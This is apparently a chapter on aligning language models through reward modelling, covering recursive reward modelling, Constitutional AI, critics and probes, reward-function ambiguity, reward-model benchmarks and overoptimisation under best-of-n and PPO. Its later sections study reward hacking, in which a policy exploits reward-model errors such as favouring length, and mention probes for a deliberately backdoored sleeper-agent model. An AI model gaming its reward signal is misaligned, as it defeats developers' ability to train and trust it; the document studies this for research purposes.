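If people can't judge a task alone, they might be able to judge it with help from an AI system trained on an easier one. Leike and colleagues call this recursive reward modelling, and it works as follows:

1. The user trains agent A₁ by ordinary reward modelling, on a task that the user can judge unaided.
2. A₁ helps the user judge the work of a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. The user's judgements train a reward model, which in turn trains A₂.
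3. A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and so on. In general, Aₖ₋₁ helps to train Aₖ.

The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging each draft would mean reading a whole book, and training might need thousands of drafts. So the user first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each assistant covers one aspect of the book and writes far less than a novel. Most educated people could do the same work. The user then rates each novel using the assistants' reports.

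The assistants give the user information, and the user still decides which novel is better. But the user relies on the assistants more at each level, and might eventually judge only a summary of other summaries.

The scheme also requires dividing the evaluation into parts that cover everything important. If no assistant checks whether the ending makes sense, the novelist could write any ending that raises its score on the other parts. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the proposal leaves out.

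The researchers leave open whether errors accumulate. If A₁ makes mistakes, A₂ learns from judgements that contain them, and may then give worse help with A₃. If each level independently spoiled 5% of the judgements that pass through it, only about 60% would be unspoiled after ten levels. Assuming independence is optimistic, because training pushes each new agent towards whatever its judges wrongly reward. The researchers hope that ensembles, or agents trained to look for earlier mistakes, could make errors shrink from one level to the next. If so, one could argue by induction that the whole series is aligned, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps the user train another.

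The evidence on summaries makes the first step of that induction look less secure. Summarising the plot is supposed to be one of the easy tasks, yet people with unlimited time missed over half the critical errors in a model's summaries. An assistant trained on their approval could leave out a plot hole without anyone noticing.

### What was new in the proposal?

Vika (2018) announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether it was just part of Paul Christiano's existing research programme. Leike replied that he wasn't entirely sure. While developing their idea, his team had thought of Christiano's "amplification" as quite different, but he now regarded recursive reward modelling as one form of amplification.

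Christiano's framework, iterated amplification, alternates between two procedures. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and using copies of the agent on each. Distillation then trains an efficient new agent to match the result. If both procedures preserve alignment, the final agent should be aligned. Christiano said that recursive reward modelling fits this framework, though he understood that DeepMind had developed it mostly independently. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano had already proposed applying reward modelling recursively in an earlier post, and asked what the paper added.

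The most obvious addition was a detailed research programme. Wei Dai was glad that Christiano's approach would get more resources but disappointed that DeepMind probably wasn't pursuing an independent one. If both programmes rely on breaking hard judgements into easier ones, the same obstacle could block both. Christiano expected almost all of the difficulty to lie in either amplification or distillation.

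Wei Dai also objected that the user may not be a reliable guide outside familiar situations. He compared the user to an AI system whose preferences make sense in a narrow range of cases and are partly random elsewhere. An agent that optimises those preferences could end up in situations where they no longer mean anything. Leike agreed that this was important but said it fell outside the paper, which focused on aligning one agent with one user. Wei Dai replied that the problem arises even with one user. He seems to be right, because assistants can give the user better information about an unfamiliar situation, but the user still has to know what to want there.

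### Labels from written principles

Developers can also have an AI system judge the output. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, with a two-stage method that used about ten written principles in place of human labels for harmlessness.

In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model may suggest an app. The developers then ask it to criticise its answer using one of the principles and to rewrite it accordingly. They repeat this with principles drawn at random and train a model on the final versions.

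In the second stage, that model writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. The developers fit a preference model to these choices and to human labels for helpfulness, then run reinforcement learning on its scores. This keeps the two steps of RLHF, but an AI system supplies half of the judgements.

This was partly a response to a mistake by human judges in Anthropic's earlier work. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant sometimes kept giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation. With written principles, developers can instead tell the model to explain its refusals, and they can change a principle without collecting thousands of new labels. A list of ten principles is also short enough for people to read, unlike tens of thousands of individual choices, which nobody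 can usefully summarise.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful, for a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the result partly reflects the new instructions. Because people decided which model was better, the experiment is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones where people can judge the answers, but it doesn't establish that AI labels are trustworthy where people can't.

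Bai and colleagues say this kind of supervision could work for more powerful systems if the supervisor is as capable as the system it supervises and stays aligned with people's goals. The second condition assumes much of what alignment research is trying to achieve. They also warn that automating more decisions could make those decisions harder to see.

### Do critics and other aids help?

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work. In the LessWrong discussion, Leike described a setup in which one agent proposes a plan, a second names the plan's biggest weakness, and the user decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is. The planner does well only if its plan holds up against the strongest objection the critic can find.

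This gives the user an easier question. A user may be unable to confirm in ten minutes that a program has no bugs, but if a critic points to line 40 and gives an input that crashes the program, the user can try it. In complexity theory terms, the planner needs a plan x that passes for every objection y, and adding more rounds of agents would in principle let people judge even harder problems. Christiano called the analogy to complexity theory loose because real training doesn't find the best plan or the best objection. If the critic misses the worst flaw, the user may approve the plan with more confidence than they would have had without a critic.

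Bai and colleagues found that having a model criticise its answer before rewriting it reduced harmfulness more than asking for a rewrite directly. Persuasive mistakes are harder to catch, and Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested critics, debates between models and similar aids on them.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect such errors in their RLHF-trained model's code without relying on human judgement. An earlier probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at recognising bad code from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on a certain trigger. On the RLHF-trained model's code, it did little better than guessing. Success on deliberately planted misbehaviour therefore isn't strong evidence that a detector will catch errors that training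 produced by accident.

Better tools for human judges look more promising. In the annotation experiment by Liu and colleagues, they made people's labels more useful, though the researchers measured usefulness by reward-model benchmarks, not by how often annotators approved convincing falsehoods.

In the same project, checking by people helped much more than checking by language models alone. AI judges also have weaknesses, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. For some tasks, developers can have a program check the answer instead.

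## Why can a reward model fit its data and still be wrong?

Even if all the judges want the same thing and make no mistakes, the reward model can still be wrong, because more than one scoring rule usually fits a set of comparisons. Training finds one rule that predicts the judges' choices, but another might predict them equally well and differ in how it ranks answers that nobody compared.

### Different rewards, same choices

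Even unlimited comparisons don't always identify a single reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions each kind of feedback cannot rule out. It treats this ambiguity as harmless for policy training if all the reward functions that fit the feedback have the same optimal policies.

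Suppose a robot takes a parcel from a shelf on each trip and either delivers it or puts it back. The true reward is 10 for delivering the parcel and 0 for picking it up or putting it back. Another reward function gives 6 for picking it up, 4 for delivering it and −6 for putting it back. Under both functions, a trip totals 10 if the parcel is delivered and 0 if it isn't, so people who compare whole trips would make the same choices under either.

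The difference between these two functions is an example of potential shaping. It gives each situation s a potential Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is 6 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise. Over a whole trip, the additions cancel except for the starting situation's potential. If every starting situation has the same potential, all returns shift by the same constant and the optimal policies stay the same. The reshaped reward may be easier to learn from, because the robot gets some reward before the delivery.

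Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare whole trajectories and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons determine the reward function except for this kind of shaping and the rewards for events the agent can never reach. Neither affects the optimal policy.

Judges who never made a mistake would reveal less than judges who sometimes do. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action with an ordinary result and a gamble with equal chances of a great result and a useless one. Perfect judges always rank great above ordinary and ordinary above useless. Values of 3, 1 and 0, respectively, fit those choices and make the gamble worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should take it. Values of 1.5, 1 and 0 fit them too, but make the gamble worth only 0.75, so the agent should choose the safe action.

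If judges sometimes make mistakes, developers could estimate how much better one result is than another from the share of people who choose it. But this works only if the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula and developers collect many judgements on each pair, which they rarely do. Developers could also estimate the difference by asking people to choose between gambles.

When a chatbot answers in one step, shaping only adds the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt, which is harmless. The differences between scores still matter under a KL penalty, because a reward model that ranks answers correctly but gets those differences wrong will train the policy to produce the wrong mixture of answers.

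Ambiguity about the reward function can be harmless in one environment and cause harm in another. Suppose a shortcut takes a robot to its destination nine times in ten and into a canal once in ten. A reward function that gives 1 for arriving and −9 for falling into the canal gives the shortcut an average reward of zero, as does one that gives zero for both outcomes. An expert's choice of route depends only on the average, so demonstrations can't show which function is correct. If ice later sends half the trips into the canal, the shortcut's average reward is −4 under the first function and still 0 under the second.

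Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of feedback leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. Comparisons of trajectories avoid the canal problem because the judges see the robot fall in. But these comparisons still don't constrain the reward for events that couldn't happen during training.

### When length explains the choices as well as quality

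Real datasets are finite, so many more scoring rules fit them. Here is an invented one with three comparisons:

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | Accurate, 150 words | Wrong, 50 words |
| How do vaccines work? | Accurate, 180 words | Wrong, 80 words |
| What causes tides? | Accurate, 200 words | Wrong, 100 words |

Let the reward be a × accuracy + b × length, where accuracy is 1 or 0 and length is in hundreds of words. The reward gap in every training pair is a + b, so all choices of a and b with the same sum fit the data equally well. The table below shows what three such choices predict for a new pair, in which the accurate answer has 60 words and the wrong one has 160.

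| Weights | Chance of the observed choices | Chance that the accurate answer wins the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 0 | 95% | 95% |
| a = 1.5, b = 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| a = 0, b = 3 | 95% | 5% |

Another thousand comparisons like the first three would not help, but a few like the new pair would. Without them, the outcome depends on the details of training. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally and the model scores the two new answers equally. But accuracy is usually harder for a network to detect than length. If the network registers accuracy half as strongly, length contributes four times as much to each gap in score, and the wrong answer gets the higher score.

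Besides length, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists markdown formatting, emojis and certain phrases among the patterns that policies exploit.

Length can be a badly misleading guide to whether an answer is correct. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and included a crude baseline that favours longer answers. The baseline chose the correct answer 50% of the time in mathematics but only 31% of the time on a set of programming problems. Some real reward models also did worse than chance on the programming problems. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 44% and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward 49%, although they scored 73% and 65% in mathematics. These figures don't establish that either model relied on length.

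In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) ran a more controlled test using UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose answers are graded for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness grade plus three-quarters of the instruction-following grade, and used it to label pairs of answers. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two grades were correlated to different degrees. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set and on pairs with a negative correlation.

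| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The ordinary test barely detects the problem. As the correlation between the training grades rises from 0 to 0.6, accuracy falls by 1.5 points on familiar pairs and by 4.8 points on pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. This is a realistic range, since the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. The gap between the columns overstates the effect, though, because there is a gap of 4.8 points even when the training grades are uncorrelated. The second kind of pair is probably harder to judge.

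### What data would separate the explanations?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a problem of cause and effect. In their account, an answer is like a drug given to a patient, and the labeller's choice is the outcome. Developers want to know what the labeller would have chosen if the answer had been shorter and otherwise the same. Nobody observes that choice, but under certain conditions developers can estimate it from other people's choices. Two of these conditions often fail in preference data:

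- **Positivity:** every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing. Answers that are both complete and concise are rare, so a dataset may contain little evidence about how people value each quality separately.
- **No confounding:** nothing may influence both the texts a person sees and the person's preferences, unless developers record it and adjust for it.

Confounding is likely when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. For example, doctors ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon and prefer the detailed ones. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour jargon in answers to medical questions, although a worried parent asking about the same illness would want plain language.

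Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on Anthropic's data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They told the reward model which criterion each judge was using, and varied how closely the criterion matched the type of prompt. When the match was perfect, the training data contained no helpfulness judgements on prompts designed to provoke harm, and the model predicted such judgements with less than 55% accuracy. Mixing the types of prompt under each criterion improved accuracy, as did changes to the network that made it harder to confuse the criterion with the type of prompt. But no design they tried generalised well when the match was perfect. The problem is harder in practice because developers often don't know which criterion a judge was using.

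They recommend assigning prompts to labellers at random and deliberately varying the features of answers. For the invented dataset, developers would pad the wrong answers or shorten the accurate ones, then ask people to compare them again. Developers have to suspect that a feature sways the comparisons before they can vary it, and nobody has a full list of such features. Artificial edits can also introduce new shortcuts. Frick and colleagues object to test sets with manufactured errors because those errors may not look like the ones models make.

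### Low average error, terrible policy

Suppose developers could measure the reward model's error against the true reward. For a given prompt, let D(y) be the share of the data made up of answer y, let r be the true reward, which runs from 0 to 1, and let r̂ be the learned reward. The average error is

Σ D(y) |r̂(y) − r(y)|

A policy's regret is the difference between the best possible true reward and the average true reward the policy earns. A small average error in the reward model does not guarantee that a policy trained on it will have small regret.

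One rare bad answer is enough to prove this. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, and an answer worth 0 makes up one millionth of the data. If a reward model scores the bad answer at 1.01 and every other answer correctly, its average error is about 0.000001. The policy that maximises this reward gives the bad answer every time, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. The same construction works for any error the developers are willing to accept, as long as the data contains a bad answer that is rare enough. It also works for the loss on comparisons, because that loss is an average too and a rare answer hardly affects it.

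A small average error does guarantee low regret if the data covers every answer well. If each answer makes up at least a share d of the data, an average error of ε limits the regret to ε/d. Neither the best answer nor the one the policy picks is rare, so a large error on either would raise the average. With ten equally common answers and an average error of 0.001, the regret is at most 0.01. But with 10^500 possible answers, some must have a share of 10^−500 or less, which makes the guarantee useless.

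A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem by itself. Suppose the data comes from the reference policy and β is 0.1. A score of 2.85 for the one-in-a-million answer is then enough to make the best policy give it 99% of the time, even though the average error is still below 0.000003. Capping scores at 1 helps much more, because the penalty then limits that answer to about 2%. Many rare bad answers could still add up to more than that.

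This worst-case result shows that such a reward model can exist. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces one or that a real policy would find the bad answer. Networks generalise, so a reward model trained on thousands of harmful answers will probably give a low score to a new one that resembles them. But testing on more data of the same kind can't confirm this, because a developer would need about a million samples to see the bad answer once.

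Less extreme versions occur in practice. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained a reward model on answers from UltraFeedback and then used it to rank answers from a policy they planned to train. The reward model ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

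The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on a benchmark. The original *RewardBench* (2024) gives the model two answers to each prompt, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because it uses four answers, of which usually only one is right. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier tests. Leading models score around 20 points lower on it than on the original.

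The best model in the paper's results, one of the Skywork models from Liu and colleagues, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at rejecting off-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as a request to avoid the letter "u". Part of the benchmark uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well there, a model must score every right answer above the wrong ones, by a margin larger than the differences among the right answers.

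Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models choose answers. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, which is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts performance in best-of-n sampling.

Benchmark scores were much less informative about training. The researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The scores helped to identify poor reward models, but decent and good ones (from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark) led to similar policies. These roughly matched a version trained with DPO on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the policy, and most of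 all when it had started from a different model. For example, the policy was a version of Tulu 3, while some reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, although both were built on the same base model. In such cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all.

The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which is sensible for comparing what each reward model can achieve. But this hides any damage from training for too long, so we can't tell from this experiment which reward models would eventually make a policy worse.

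Frick and colleagues instead used human votes to compare models trained with different reward models. They had nine reward models each label answers from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The best copy scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four copies scored between 1172 and 1176, so training on those reward models' labels brought no measurable improvement.

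Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with these results, perhaps partly because the researchers chose models that already did well on it, so their scores varied little. The researchers' own benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77. But with only nine models, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many possible measures on the same nine. Perhaps most usefully, they found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average did. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

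Researchers still use RewardBench 2 in 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the questions with several right answers because its method asks a judge to pick the best of four answers. It uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop written guidance for the judge and tests that guidance on the rest. This is a fair test of whether the guidance works on similar cases, but not of how the judge would handle a policy's own answers.

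### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be poor for training a policy. Training makes an answer more likely to the extent that its score exceeds the average score of the policy's answers. If the blunt, vague and warm answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order is right, but the scores are so close that the policy hardly changes.

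Razin and colleagues measure this by reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of a policy's answers and their mean. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore makes this lower bound ten times as large, however accurate the reward model is.

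A reward model may use most of its score range to separate gibberish from sensible text, leaving almost no difference between the sensible answers the policy actually writes. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't fix this, because the differences keep the same relative sizes. GRPO's rescaling should enlarge the small differences between sensible answers, but it also enlarges small grading errors.

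To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate copy with low variance by pushing its scores closer together without changing their order. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly with this copy than with several less accurate reward models. Early in training, using one of those less accurate models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage faded with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

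After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The comparison covered only a handful of reward functions, including the one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In a separate test with public reward models, one model had poor accuracy but the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own score the most but didn't produce the best true reward.

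These results help explain why benchmarks predict best-of-n sampling better than they predict training. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no test of a reward model on its own can measure it. Razin and colleagues found that different policies learned best from different reward models.

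### Labels on the policy's own answers

Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons between the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues varied the share of prompts with such comparisons and used UltraFeedback answers for the rest. They labeled all the comparisons with ArmoRM.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
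|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

A mixture of the policy's own answers and other answers looks best. Using the policy's own answers for half the prompts raises accuracy on those answers by 5.3 points and lowers it elsewhere by only 0.4. Going from 75% to 100% adds another 0.4 points but lowers accuracy elsewhere by 10.2. The broader accuracy matters because training changes what the policy writes, which also makes the labels on its own answers go out of date.

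Developers can also audit a reward model before using it. They could pad a correct answer with repetition and check that its score doesn't rise, then run similar checks for formatting or tone. Such tests are easy to run and would catch the length shortcut in the invented dataset, but they only find shortcuts that someone thought to look for. The results from Frick and colleagues are a reason to report a reward model's performance in its worst category as well as its average.

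Huang and colleagues try to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. They feed it the policy's internal activity and retrain a small part of it after each policy update. Win rates on a summarising task were 6.3 points higher than with ordinary training. However, the method treats the answer the reward model scores highest as preferred and the answer it scores lowest as rejected. Retraining on these pairs may help the reward model follow changes in the policy's writing, but if it already scores long wrong answers above short accurate ones, the pairs will reinforce that mistake.

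## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a reward model?

Policy training searches for answers with high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training rewards both in the same way. A harder search is more likely to find overrated answers.

Exploiting such an error to get a high reward is called reward hacking. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

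### How a rare bad answer takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. The true reward is the chance that an answer is acceptable. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true reward plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Spurious feature | Score |
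|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward model would do well in an ordinary test, because its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with the true reward on answers from the reference policy. It wrongly ranks the third answer highest, but the reference policy produces that answer only once in 50 attempts.

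The next table uses the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty. A lower β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

| β | Probability of third answer | Average score | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.62 | **0.86** | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 2.3 |
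| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 3.9 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the only way to raise the score further is to replace the first answer with the third. Each replacement raises the score by 0.02 and lowers the true reward by 0.5. When β is below about 0.008, the policy ends up worse than before training, even though its average score rose at every step.

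Best-of-n sampling has the same problem, because it picks the third answer whenever that answer is among the samples. The average true reward is 0.84 with four samples, 0.76 with 16 and 0.47 with 100.

### When the error is only noise

The reward model in this example makes a systematic mistake, but random errors also make a policy look better than it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case in which the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the average true reward of answers with a proxy reward of v is

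v × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance. If the truth and the noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real.

Suppose both variances are 1 and we choose the best of 16 answers. The winner's proxy reward averages 2.50, but its true reward averages only 1.25. With a perfect reward model, the true reward would average 1.77. The noise therefore lowers the average true reward by about 0.5, and the winner's average proxy reward is twice its average true reward.

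This is called regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean. It is disappointing but not dangerous, because a higher proxy reward still means a higher true reward on average. If a policy gets worse as its score rises, there must be another cause.

Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be extremal Goodhart, where optimisation pushes the policy beyond the range of answers the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but an answer ten times the usual length may not be. In causal Goodhart, the reward model relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the reward model, which the researchers thought their models were too weak to do.

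### The 2022 experiments

Measuring overoptimisation with people would require a huge number of judgements, because someone would have to evaluate the policy at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

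They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient on the KL penalty. Roughly, α is how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β is how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

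We can find the peak of each curve by setting its slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β), with a gain of α² / (4β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25 nats. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

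d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8, where d = 4.5 and the KL is 20 nats. It returns to zero at d = 12.2, or 148 nats. The coefficients for the two methods aren't comparable. With β = 0.2, the second formula would peak at almost 3,000 nats.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Unfortunately, they couldn't find a good formula for the proxy reward, which is the only curve that developers can see in practice.

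Larger reward models were more robust, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results substantially, whereas repeating the same ones four times in training had no benefit.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, since it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. The researchers tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that stronger policies aren't better at exploiting a reward model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* later reported the opposite, and its developers switched to a larger judge because of it.

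Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same improvement. The methods looked more alike when compared by proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

The gold model stands in for people's judgements, so the experiments can't show what happens when people approve of bad answers. The gold and proxy models were also both versions of GPT-3, and may have shared weaknesses that a person would notice. Real overoptimisation could start earlier than these curves suggest.

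### How much do more labels help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

Either the KL budget or the number of labels, whichever is more restrictive, limits how much the policy can improve. Increasing only the other does not help.

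Their theory treats the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, and the pairs to compare are chosen without such knowledge too. The gain is then at most

s√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two parts. The first uses a standard inequality: if a policy is K nats from the reference policy, the average of any quantity f under it is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. For normal rewards, the logarithm is at most t²s²/2, so

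t × gain ≤ K + t²s²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/s, which gives the tightest limit, leaves a gain of at most s√(2K).

The second part depends on the number of compared answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so it can expect only the mean reward from them. At best, it can pick the top answer out of those 2pM, and the highest of N normal draws is on average no more than s√(2 log N) above the mean. Allowing for prompts with no relevant compared answer adds the 1 inside the logarithm.

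Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. The policy then draws as many of the relevant answers as its KL budget allows and picks the highest-ranked one. Noisy labels following the Bradley–Terry formula lower the constant but not the rate of growth.

Adding labels therefore raises the ceiling only slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) from 3.21 to 3.55, which raises the ceiling by only 11%. Doubling the ceiling would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The sensible KL budget also grows slowly, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in labels.

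To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 pairs. On 128 new prompts, they applied best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the peak gold reward for each amount of training data.

For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish its fit from that of √(log M). With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. With clean labels, √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better. There is therefore strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

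Several of the theory's assumptions could matter in practice. One is that a label on one answer gives no information about other answers, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. Experiments with real networks showed the same pattern, which is reassuring, but they used no human labels and reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a policy.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the true reward falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the labels, so stronger optimisation never lowers the true reward. The drop in real systems comes from errors in the reward model that the best possible estimate would not have.

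### Does a KL penalty prevent overoptimisation?

The usual defence is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalties and found that a larger penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably change the gold reward. The larger penalty also made training settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would.

The penalty affected where the policy ended up on the curve but didn't improve the curve itself. It is still useful if developers choose that point well, but the best point depends on the true reward, which they can't see. The finding may also help explain why the Olmo 3 team could drop the penalty without obvious harm. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

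KL is also a crude measure of risk. It counts every change in the policy's probabilities, including changes of wording that don't affect quality, yet a small, harmful change may barely increase it. In Gans's example, raising the third answer's probability from 2% to 10% adds only 0.08 nats if the other two keep their relative proportions.

How well a penalty works depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If the errors are normal with standard deviation s, the inequality from the previous proof also applies to them, so K nats can add at most s√(2K) of false reward. At 8 nats, the limit is four standard deviations.

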